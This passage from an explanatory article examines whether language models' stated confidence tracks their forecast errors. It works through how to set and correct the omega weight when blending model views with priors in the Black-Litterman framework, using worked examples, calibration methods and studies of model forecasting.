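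The final standings of the trading tournament are only weak evidence that stated confidence tracks errors. Qwen3 Max won, and AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that it also stated the highest confidence and took the largest positions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives Qwen3 Max's final balance as $12,231, against $4,126 for GPT-5 in last place. But the most confident of six models would win one season in six by luck alone, and large positions make both extreme gains and extreme losses more likely. Setting omega requires comparing the trades a single model was sure of with the trades it was not.

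Nof1's records may contain fewer independent judgements than they seem to. In one trade Nof1 describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with a confidence of 0.72. Nearly 16 hours and 443 evaluations later, with the price close to the model's target, it still reported 0.72. The prompt listed the model's open positions along with the original confidence score, so the model may have been copying the number.

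Even a careful analysis of trades would be unlikely to detect a relationship between stated confidence and error, because noisy returns obscure differences in accuracy, as they do in an analyst's record. If a model's confident forecasts of the example share had an omega of 1 and its other forecasts an omega of 16, it would take about 12,000 independent yearly forecasts in each group for the gap between their squared errors to reach two standard errors. A few weeks of trading can't show whether stated confidence is useful.

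### A betting game with play money

The strongest evidence for stated confidence comes from a pilot study of bets, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025). Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each of the six had answered each question correctly. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

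The predictors started with a million units of a fictional currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. They won the amount they bet if the prediction was correct and lost it if it was wrong. The 100 questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each of the first three rounds the predictors learned which answers had been right. Each predictor played the game three times, for a total of 5,400 bets.

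| Stake | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly more accurate, and only two of the 170 largest bets lost. The same three models were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% in a separate set of runs without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Betting may not have improved the predictions, but a user could use the size of the stakes to help tell good predictions from bad ones.

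The rules of the game explain part of the pattern. A predictor could not stake more than its balance in a round, so its 150 bets in the first round could average at most 6,667. By the end, the average balance had grown to 6.7 million, and accuracy had risen from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Large bets were therefore more common in later rounds, when predictions were more accurate overall. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups of larger bets were more accurate than the last round's average.

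The choice of answering models matters more. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two got 22% and 38% right. A predictor could do well by betting heavily on the strong models without judging the questions. In most runs with stakes, the predictors backed the strong models on every question. A predictor that always backed the four strong models and bet against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the actual predictors were.

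Knowing which predictions are safe is still a form of confidence, and a blending rule could use it, but a table of each answering model's past accuracy would have supplied much of the same information. Todasco would need to compare large and small bets on the same answering model to show that the stakes added information beyond that. The runs without stakes collected only yes-or-no predictions, so we also can't tell from the pilot whether stakes are more informative than a plain percentage.

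### Why the results differ

One reason is that some predictions in Todasco's game were close to certain and others were hard, so even a crude sense of difficulty sorted them well. Forecasts of next week's stock returns are all difficult, and noise hides any differences between them. A confidence score can rank forecasts only if some are better than others. A user who finds that confidence works on a mixed set of questions should therefore check that it also works on the narrower set the blend will use.

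How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. The models in Todasco's game had to divide a limited budget among 150 bets, which forced them to compare the predictions with one another. They also saw their results after each round and could adjust. A model that gives a confidence score for a single forecast has no other forecasts to compare it with and no past results to learn from. This may be why the stakes in Todasco's game worked better than the verbal scores in the test by Dai and colleagues, though nobody has tried both methods on the same questions.

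Another option is to ignore the model's stated confidence and use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. On FermiEval, this raised the coverage of GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals from 63% to 85% on the same questions. Some of the gain came from intervals that were wider than necessary, and at the 90% level the new intervals scored worse than the stated ones on a measure that penalises both width and misses.

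The same approach failed in the test by Dai and colleagues. Deriving the forecast from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.230. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the model writing out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning had usually settled on "yes" or "no" before the model gave its answer, so the probability was close to 0 or 1. In contrast, the model on FermiEval answered with a number straight away.

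How well stated confidence tracks errors also differs between models, and a user could not predict the differences from the models' general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had much better interval coverage than Haiku 4.5, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly worse event probabilities than Opus 4.1. DeepSeek and Qwen answered Nel's questions about equally well, but only DeepSeek's confidence helped to identify the right answers. A user who switches models, even to a newer version of the same one, would have to check the new model's confidence against its errors again.

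## What does a wrong confidence do to the blended forecast?

If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, the coverage of the stated intervals determines the error in omega. The 95% intervals that Hobor and colleagues collected contained the truth at most 44% of the time. A 95% interval extends 1.96 stated standard deviations on each side of the forecast, but 44% of values in a normal distribution lie within 0.583 standard deviations of the centre. At 44% coverage, the actual standard deviation is therefore 1.96/0.583, or 3.36, times the stated one. Omega is a variance, so its correct value is 3.36 squared, or about 11.3, times the stated one.

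| Intervals | Requested coverage | Actual coverage | True standard deviation ÷ stated | True omega ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 | 11 |
| Hobor and colleagues, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 | 300 |
| FermiEval, average model | 99% | 65% | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| FermiEval, GPT-4o mini | 90% | 63% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| FermiEval, GPT-4o mini | 95% | 59% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
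| FermiEval, GPT-4o mini | 99% | 64% | 2.8 | 7.9 |

The last three rows come from the same model and the same questions, so a multiplier is valid only for the confidence level at which it was measured. The FermiEval multipliers also don't carry over to share returns, because Epstein and colleagues scored the answers as powers of ten, where an error of 1 means an answer ten times too large or too small.

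The conversion probably gives too small a correction, because coverage measures how often the truth falls outside an interval but not how far outside. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for data with occasional huge errors, 44% coverage implies an omega 27 times the stated one, not 11 times.

In the share example, where the prior variance is 4, an omega of 1 gave the forecast of 11% a weight of 0.80 and a posterior of 9.8%. If that omega comes from a model whose 95% intervals contain the outcome 44% of the time, omega should be 11.3, which lowers the weight to 4/(4 + 11.3) = 0.26 and the posterior to 6.6%.

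To compare the two weights, write P for the prior variance, V for the true variance of the view's error and w for the weight on the view. If the two errors are unrelated and neither source is biased, the blend has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)²P + w²V

The table applies this with P at 4 and V at 11.3.

| Omega entered | Weight on the view | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11.3 |
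| 1 (as stated) | 0.80 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 (a quarter of the true value) | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| 11.3 (the true value) | 0.26 | 2.95 |
| 45.2 (four times the true value) | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| Infinite (prior alone) | 0 | 4.0 |

The view contains useful information, since the right weight reduces the error from 4.0 to 2.95, but weighting it by its stated confidence nearly doubles the error. The posterior is also overconfident. The formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.89 points, but the true figure is 2.7, so its 90% intervals would contain the truth only about 41% of the time.

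### When blending is worse than ignoring the view

The blend beats the prior alone when its expected squared error is below P. Write S for the omega that the user enters, so that w = P/(P + S). The condition (1 − w)²P + w²V < P simplifies to wV < (2 − w)P, and substituting for w gives

V < P + 2S

The view's true variance must be smaller than the prior variance plus twice the stated variance. In the share example, the limit is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, and the true variance of 11.3 is almost twice that.

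A view more accurate than the prior therefore can't make the blend worse than the prior, however overconfident it is, because V is already below P. An omega that is too large wastes information, but the blend still improves on the prior. *Observation errors* (Bormann, 2026), a lecture on weather forecasting, makes both points, with an earlier forecast as the prior and new observations as the views. It advises that overestimating errors tends to be safer than underestimating them.

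The next table gives the limit for several stated standard deviations, with the prior variance still at 4. The last column converts the limit into coverage.

| Stated standard deviation of the view | Weight on the view | Largest true standard deviation at which blending helps | Lowest coverage of 95% intervals at which blending helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.1 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 58% |
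| 2 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 81% |

Coverage of 44% therefore harms the blended forecast in every row but the first. A model that states a standard deviation of 0.5 points and understates it by a factor of 3.4 has a true standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is still better than the prior's 2. Users can't judge from coverage alone whether a model's views will help, because that also depends on how good the prior is.

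An overstated prior variance does the same damage, since the weight depends only on the ratio of the prior variance to omega. Eyre and Hilton (2010), in *Beyond optimal estimation*, work out this case for satellite measurements at the Met Office, Britain's weather service. When the measurement's error variance is at least about half the assumed prior variance, overstating the prior variance by a factor of somewhere between 2.2 and 4.0 is enough to put the blend in what they call the "danger zone", where it is worse than the prior. Tau is easy to misjudge by more than that. The tau in Lee and colleagues' test may have been 252 times too large for daily returns.

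### When the ranking is unreliable

So far the model's confidence has been at the wrong level. To see the effect of a wrong ranking, suppose half of a model's views have an error variance of 1, the other half have an error variance of 9, and the model labels each view "sure" or "unsure". The prior variance is still 4.

A user who trusts the labels enters an omega of 1 for the sure views and 9 for the unsure ones, which gives weights of 0.80 and 0.31. A user who ignores the labels enters an omega of 5, the average variance, for every view. The weight is then always 0.44, and the expected squared error is 2.22.

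With the labels at face value, the expected squared error depends on which kind of view gets which label:

- 0.80 for an accurate view labelled sure;
- 2.01 for an accurate view labelled unsure;
- 2.77 for an inaccurate view labelled unsure;
- 5.92 for an inaccurate view labelled sure.

Mislabelling an inaccurate view as sure adds 3.15 to the error, while mislabelling an accurate view as unsure adds 1.21. The next table shows the average error when the model correctly labels a given share of each kind of view.

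| Labels that are right | Labels at face value | Constant weight | Labels with corrected omegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.88 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 60% | 2.66 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| 70% | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| 80% | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 2.22 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 1.78 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

If the user takes the labels at face value, about 80% of them must be right to match a constant weight. The last column shows the result when the user instead sets each label's omega to the average true variance of the views that carry it. When 70% of the labels are right, 70% of the sure views have a variance of 1 and 30% have a variance of 9, which averages 3.4. The average for the unsure views is 6.6. The weights move much closer together, from 0.80 and 0.31 to 0.54 and 0.38, and the error falls to 2.16.

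Weak confidence can therefore help once the user has corrected it, although the gain at 70% is only about 3%. A well-chosen constant lowers the error from 4 to 2.22, and perfect labels would lower it only to 1.78. In this example, most of the benefit of blending comes from getting the average omega right.

Labels could matter more if the views differed more in quality. If the inaccurate half had a variance of 100 instead of 9, a constant weight would give an error of 3.71 and perfect labels would give 2.32. But labels taken at face value would have to be right 96% of the time to beat the constant weight, and at 70% they would give an error of 11.8. With corrected omegas, labels that are right 70% of the time would give an error of 3.66, hardly better than the constant weight, because a few very inaccurate forecasts among the sure ones force the user to give all of them less weight.

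### Bias

If a view is biased, replace V in these formulas with the view's mean squared error, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. A view with a standard deviation of 1 point and a bias of 2 points has a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. That is just below the limit of 6, and a weight of 0.80 gives a blended error of 3.36. Raising omega to 5 lowers the blended error to 2.22. Subtracting the bias from the forecast instead would lower it to 0.80, so correcting the forecast is better than raising omega when the size of the bias is known.

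The size of the error may vary from question to question, though. Hobor and colleagues found that the models' answers on the American health survey were closer to the truth than a naive answer of 50% on 97.5% of questions whose true value was below 20%, but on only 57.8% of those whose true value was above 50%. They suggest that models default to low figures when uncertain. Adding a fixed number of points to every answer would help with common conditions but make good answers about rare ones worse.

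A bias in the views does little damage when their other errors are large. Chen and Lim simulated a market with 20 assets and views on 15 of them. The classical model's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.30 with unbiased views, 1.25 when the views were on average 30 percentage points too low, and 1.27 when they were 30 points too high. These differences are within the standard errors. The other errors had a standard deviation of about 113 points, so the bias added only about 7% to the views' mean squared error.

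Chen and Lim also ran the simulation with a prior that was 15 points too low for every asset. The Sharpe ratio was 1.28 when the views were unbiased. It fell to 0.99 when the views were also too low, which made the prior's error worse, and rose to 1.49 when they were too high, which offset part of that error. An investor who knew the biases would have achieved 1.95.

### Errors shared with the prior

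Random errors can also point the same way as the prior's. J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger gave the best weight for this case in 1969, in a paper on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). If p and v are the standard deviations of the prior and the view, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the view is

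w = (p² − ρpv)/(p² + v² − 2ρpv)

With no correlation, this reduces to the usual rule. The weight falls to zero when ρ equals p/v. In the share example, with a true omega of 11.3, p is 2 and v is 3.36, so the weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.595. The Black-Litterman formula has no input for ρ, so it gives the view a weight of 0.26 at any correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the view | Expected squared error, best weight | Expected squared error, weight of 0.26 |
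|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 3.44 | 3.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 3.83 | 3.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.51 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 3.58 | 5.03 |

When the correlation between the model's errors and the prior's errors is above about 0.4, the blend is less accurate than the prior alone, even though omega is exactly right. A user could correct the model's stated confidence perfectly and still lose accuracy by adding its views to market prices that already contain the same mistakes.

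The weight in the last row is negative because the two errors usually go together and the view's are larger. A view far above the prior therefore suggests that both are too high, so the best estimate, 3.2%, is below both. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that such weights are hard to use in practice because small errors in the inputs change them drastically. For example, with a correlation of 0.95 and a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the best weight on the view is 1.0 if its standard deviation is 1.9 points and 0.02 if it is 2.1. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which makes the combination more stable, though Radchenko and colleagues find that a cut-off other than zero often works better.

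Forecasts of returns fall into this unstable region because errors measured against actual returns all contain the same random return. With a return variance of 400, two forecasts whose own errors are unrelated would show an error correlation of 0.98. The formula still gives the right weight, (404 − 400)/(404 + 411.3 − 800) = 0.26, but it divides one small difference between large numbers by another, and a short record gives poor estimates of such differences.

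*Combining Forecasts* (2020), a research review, reports that forecasts "are almost always positively correlated and often highly so." In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between human experts' judgements of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The correlation between the experts' errors may be lower, because good experts agree partly because they are right. Broomell and Budescu's model attributes much of the agreement to overlapping information, and language models and traders often use the same news.

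### Many views with one mistake

A user who asks ten models, or one model ten times, meets the same problem among the views. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If J sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is

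J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten views are equivalent to 1.22 independent views. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, however many views the user collects.

Suppose each of the ten views has a true variance of 11.3, and the user enters 11.3 for each but leaves out the correlations between the views, which belong in the off-diagonal entries of Ω. The formula then treats the views as independent and gives their average a variance of 1.13 and a weight of 0.78. The true variance of the average is 9.3, so the right weight is 0.30. The excess weight raises the expected squared error from 2.8 to 5.8, again worse than the prior's 4.

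The same omission distorts views about different assets. A model that is too optimistic about technology companies will overestimate all of them but may still rank them well. Bormann illustrates this with two measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Treating them as independent understates the error in their average and overstates the error in their difference.

The effect is large for two shares, A and B, whose prior variances are each 4 and whose prior errors have a correlation of 0.5. The model's views on the two shares each have a variance of 11.3, and the errors in those views have a correlation of 0.8.

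| | Weight if views are treated as independent | Right weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of A and B | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A user who ignores the correlation puts too much trust in the model's forecast of how well the two shares will do together, and far too little in its forecast of which will do better. If the model has a strong bias shared across its forecasts, raising every omega would correct the first error but make the second worse.

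### From estimates to positions

An investor uses an optimiser to turn the posterior into holdings, and the optimiser can magnify a small error in the estimates. In Chen and Lim's summary of the classical model, the best holdings are the posterior expected returns multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix and divided by the investor's risk aversion. For a single share with a standard deviation of 20 points and He and Litterman's risk aversion of 2.5, an expected return of 5% puts 50% of the investor's money in the share and the rest in cash. The correct posterior of 6.6% raises the holding to 66%, and the overconfident one of 9.8% to 98%.

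The distortion is much worse when a model's forecasts for two similar shares are on opposite sides of their priors. Suppose A and B each have a prior of 5%, and the correlation is 0.9 both between their returns and between the errors in their priors. The model forecasts 11% for A and −1% for B.

| | Holding of A | Holding of B |
|---|---|---|
| No views | 26% | 26% |
| Omega of 11.3 for each view | 47% | 6% |
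| Omega of 1 for each view | 198% | −145% |

The overconfident investor borrows heavily and bets against B. The prior strongly implies that such similar shares will earn similar returns, so the prior variance of the difference in their returns is only 0.8. The weight on the model's view of that difference should be 0.03, but the stated confidence makes it 0.29. When the prior variance is small compared with omega, the weight is almost inversely proportional to omega, so nearly all of an elevenfold error in omega carries through to the size of the bet.

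Overconfidence affects both the expected return and the variance that the optimiser uses in versions of the model where omega refers to the actual return, as in Chen and Lim's summary. The formula raises the first and lowers the second. If a language model forecasts a return of 11% with a stated standard deviation of 10 points, the share's variance falls from 400 to 80 and the holding rises from 50% to 490%. If the true omega is 11.3 times the stated one, the holding should be 89%. Chen and Lim's generalised model adds the uncertainty about biases to the variance, which shrinks the holdings of the assets whose expected returns are least certain.

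An optimiser also favours the assets with the highest posteriors, which tend to be those that the model has overestimated. Suppose there are 50 unrelated shares, each with a prior of 5% with a variance of 4, and a view on each with a true variance of 11.3. If the user gives every view a weight of 0.80, the share with the highest posterior will have a posterior of about 12.0% on average, but its true expected return will average only 7.3%. With the right weight of 0.26, the same share would rank first, but its posterior would also average 7.3%.

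## Can stated confidence be corrected before it is used as a weight?

The right weight depends on the true size of a model's errors, which a user can't know when the model makes a forecast but can estimate from a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. If a model's 95% intervals have contained the truth only 44% of the time, its next interval is probably too narrow as well, and the user can use the record to judge roughly how much to widen it.

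### Stretching intervals

Hobor and colleagues corrected their models' intervals with conformal prediction, a method that widens intervals according to past errors without assuming that those errors are normally distributed. It has three steps:

1. For each past forecast, divide the error by the width of the stated interval.
2. Sort these scores and find the one that the required share of future scores should not exceed.
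3. Make each new interval extend that many stated widths on either side of the estimate.

Suppose a model gave 90% intervals for ten quantities whose true values are now known. The errors and widths below are in percentage points, and each estimate lies at the centre of its interval.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
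| Stated width | 10 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

An interval contains the truth if its score is 0.5 or less, so only five of the ten intervals contained it. If the next question is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to fall below all ten scores, above them all, or into any of the nine gaps between them. The chance that it will be no higher than 1.50, the highest of the ten, is therefore 10 in 11, or 91%. A 90% interval therefore has to extend 1.50 stated widths on each side, making it three times the stated width. Ten cases are only just enough for a 90% interval, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

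If the same model forecasts 11% for the example share and gives a 90% interval of 9% to 13% for the expected return, the corrected interval is 5% to 17%. This raises omega ninefold, from 1.5 to 13.3. With the prior variance still at 4, the weight on the view falls from 0.73 to 0.23, and the posterior falls from 9.4% to 6.4%.

Omega is a variance, though, so a user who only wants a weight doesn't need a coverage guarantee. They can convert each stated width into a standard deviation, divide the corresponding error by it, square the result and average over the ten cases. This gives a multiplier of 7.1 for omega and a posterior of 6.7%. The average uses all ten errors, while the conformal factor here depends only on the worst one.

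Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, using 30% of the answers, and tested it on the other 70%. They report that coverage approached 95% for most combinations. The factors were typically between 2 and 5, and they describe this as expanding the intervals two to five times. But their formula extends the interval on each side of the estimate by the factor times the full original width, so the new intervals were typically 4 to 10 times as wide.

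Each dataset had 100 questions, so at most 30 answers determined each factor. With 19 to 38 answers, the rule for a 95% interval selects the largest score, so a single bad answer sets the width of every interval in the group. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 answers per group, but the largest of 15 scores guarantees only about 94% coverage.

Stretching every interval by the same factor corrects the level of confidence but leaves the ranking of forecasts unchanged. Using a separate factor for each subject can improve the ranking between subjects. If a model needs a factor of 5 on health questions and 2 on questions about jobs, the correction moves weight from the health forecasts to the job forecasts, but the order within each subject stays the same.

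Epstein and colleagues used a different version of the method on FermiEval. They measured how far each true answer lay outside the stated interval, took the required quantile of those distances, and extended both ends of every new interval by that amount. They fitted the correction on 500 questions and tested it on another 500, where coverage was close to every level they requested.

They also graded the intervals with the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the truth, so a method can't do well just by widening its intervals. Lower scores are better. Their headline 54% fall in the score matches the result for GPT-4o mini's 99% intervals. Averaged over three models, the score fell by 59% for 99% intervals, 28% for 95% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals. The gain is largest at 99% because the penalty there is 200 times the distance by which an interval misses.

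Adding a constant to the interval widths keeps their order but makes them proportionally more alike. If two views have 90% intervals 4 and 12 points wide, multiplying the widths by three gives 12 and 36, with weights of 0.23 and 0.03. Adding 4 points to each end instead gives 12 and 20, with weights of 0.23 and 0.10. Adding relies less on the stated difference in confidence between the two shares, which is safer when stated confidence is weak at ranking forecasts by accuracy.

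Conformal correction does little for intervals that already have about the right coverage. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, a 2026 study of the British electricity market, corrected the 90% intervals of a neural network that already had 89.5% coverage. A fixed correction raised coverage to 91.2% and one that kept updating raised it to 90.0%, but both widened the intervals, which made the Winkler score slightly worse.

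### Correcting event probabilities

For event probabilities, the standard repair is Platt scaling. It takes the log-odds of each stated probability, multiplies them by one number and adds another:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The user chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. For an overconfident model, a is below 1. Setting a to 0.5 and b to zero halves the log-odds of a 90% forecast from 2.2 to 1.1, which lowers the forecast to 75%. A negative b lowers every forecast, which helps if the model predicts "yes" too often.

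Isotonic regression replaces forecasts with the frequencies observed in the past, adjusted so that the corrected values never fall as the forecasts rise. It does this without assuming a formula. Suppose a model made 50 forecasts each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the events happened 50%, 40%, 65% and 70% of the time. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. Forecasts of 60% and 70% both become 45%, while 80% becomes 65% and 90% becomes 70%.

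Dai and colleagues tried both on their 1,614 test questions, using a variant of Platt scaling that works on the probability itself. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column, the AUC, measures ranking. It is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
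|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

A constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141 on these questions, so the model's forecasts beat it only after correction. The two standard methods cut the calibration error by about two thirds but left the ranking almost unchanged, because neither can reverse the order of two forecasts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, also from 2026, reports the same pattern. Platt scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 for four untrained models, while no model's AUC changed by more than 0.003.

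Stronger systems may gain less from correction. In preliminary tests, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that Platt scaling improved Kimi K2.5's forecasts slightly, and more when the model could not see a market price. It found no statistically clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These methods correct the event probability, not the confidence in it. The right weight for a corrected forecast of 75% could still be 0.8 or 0.1, so a user who wants to blend it with a base rate still needs a way to set omega.

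### A calibrator that supplies an omega

Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model, with a billion parameters, that reads the question and another model's forecast. It outputs a distribution over the event's probability, built from five beta distributions. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its variance can serve as omega.

The calibrator cannot learn that variance from outcomes alone. A beta distribution worth 50 observations, 30 for "yes" and 20 for "no", has a mean of 60%, and so does one worth 5 observations, 3 for "yes" and 2 for "no". Both give a single event the same 60% chance, so its outcome cannot be evidence for one over the other. But their standard deviations are 7 and 20 points. If the base rate is 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the first distribution gets a weight of 0.68 and moves the estimate to 50%, while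 the second gets 0.20 and moves it to 36%.

Dai and colleagues fill this gap with human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they train the calibrator to match the spread of the forecasts people submitted. Polymarket has no such forecasts, so they use the spread of the market price between each market's opening and closing.

The calibrator takes the question as input, so it can lower one forecast of 80% more than another and change how the forecasts rank. The AUC for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.723 to 0.742. When Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on outcomes alone, it rose to 0.732.

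The calibrator's variance has two weaknesses as an omega. First, it reflects how much people disagree, which may differ from how wrong the model is. If all the forecasters make the same mistake, they will agree closely and the variance will be small. A market price can also swing widely because news keeps arriving, even if traders never doubted what the news meant. Second, a calibrator trained to match human forecasts will tend to share their errors, so if the prior is a market price or a crowd forecast, the view may add little to it.

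Letting the calibrator read more than the question might improve the ranking further, but the evidence is mixed. Giving it the first model's reasoning barely changed its results. Reasoning helped much more in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to revise several related forecasts together, such as the chances that a candidate wins by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The revisions lowered a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score by 9.3% when the model could see the reasoning and by 2.7% when it could not. Reasoning may have helped more here because a mistake in one forecast is easier to spot beside related ones.

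### Training the model itself

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to change how a model arrives at its probabilities. The model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. For forecasts, the usual reward is one minus the Brier score. The model earns the highest average reward by stating the true chance of an event, because it can reduce the error in its stated probability but not the randomness of the event. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this reward to teach agents to estimate how likely they are to complete a task.

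The popular training method GRPO can undo this because of how it scales rewards. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 99%. The 99% forecast gets 0.09 more reward if the event happens and 0.49 less if it doesn't. Its average reward is therefore lower, so training should favour 70%. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes the better one's advantage the same size every time. The 99% forecast then gets that advantage 70% of the time and an equal penalty 30% of the time, so training favours it.

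Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared the two versions on artificial data. Dropping the division cut calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002 and raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.823, improving both the level and the ranking of stated confidence. The share of correct yes-or-no answers was 75.1% either way. Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, also dropped the division, because it hides the large penalty that a confident mistake should bring.

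In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues added web search to the training. They trained a Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters to keep out anything published after each forecast date. On 265 later questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the model submitted a forecast on only 79% of the questions before training and on nearly all of them afterwards.

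The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues excluded any with a market price below 10% or above 90%. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't score worse than 0.25 on any set of questions, so the model's confidence still needed correction.

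Single outcomes are a noisy training signal, because an event correctly forecast at 70% still fails to happen three times in ten. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, found that models trained on outcomes learned to answer 50% to every question. Training them to match market prices worked better. Levy has since added that the outcome-based runs included GRPO's division, which probably weakened them. Training on market prices, like training on human forecasts, also teaches the model to repeat the prior.

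Some training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward each answer will earn. For numerical forecasts, a critic can provide something close to an omega. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) bases the reward on the size of the error and keeps the critic after training to estimate how far off each new forecast will be. On predictions in healthcare and finance, the critic's estimates matched the errors much better than the model's stated confidence did. A critic can improve both level and ranking. If it learned from actual returns, though, its estimates would include the randomness of those returns, which does not belong in omega.

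### Estimating omega from a track record

Most users can't retrain the model they use, but they can measure its errors. Florencio writes that omega requires calibrated beliefs about the reliability of one's own judgement, and users can replace those beliefs with a measured track record. The following procedure takes several safeguards from *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), which used past results to set the weights of language models in forecasts of events.

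1. **Collect resolved forecasts.** They should come from the same version of the model, with the same prompt and settings, and cover the same kind of question. For each forecast in the test, use only outcomes that were known when the model made it.
2. **Measure the errors.** Subtract any average bias from the forecasts, then square the remaining errors. If the view concerns an expected value, subtract the variance of the outcome around that value.
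3. **Group the forecasts by stated confidence.** Two or three groups are enough, since each needs its own estimate.
4. **Pull small groups toward the overall error.** Tiwari and colleagues give a group with n resolved questions a weight of n/(n + 50) and the overall fit the rest.
5. **Compare with a constant omega.** Blend a separate set of forecasts both ways and keep the groups only if they give a smaller error.

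Suppose a model forecasts the expected growth of companies' sales. Actual growth varies around the expected value with a variance of 9, and the prior variance is 4. The user has 200 resolved forecasts with no average bias.

| | Surer group | Less sure group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Mean squared error | 12 | 18 | 16.5 |
| After subtracting outcome noise | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
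| After pulling toward the overall figure | 5.3 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Weight on the view | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Without the fourth step, the weights would have been 0.57 and 0.31. The adjustment is justified because the difference of 6 between the two groups has a standard error of about 3.2 and could be partly due to chance.

The final comparison is the hardest to pass. In the earlier example, when 70% of a model's labels were right, corrected omegas reduced the blend's squared error by only about 3% compared with a constant. Detecting a gain that small at two standard errors would take roughly 600 held-out questions if the outcomes contained no noise, about 3,000 with a noise variance of 9, and more than 100,000 with a variance of 400, as in yearly share returns. A user with a few hundred cases will seldom be able to show that stated confidence helps, and should use the constant omega when they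 can't.

Event probabilities pose a problem at the second step, because the noise to subtract depends on the event's true chance, which nobody knows. Tiwari and colleagues avoid it by estimating the weight directly. In their formula for one model, the best weight is

average of (view − prior) × (outcome − prior) ÷ average of (view − prior)²

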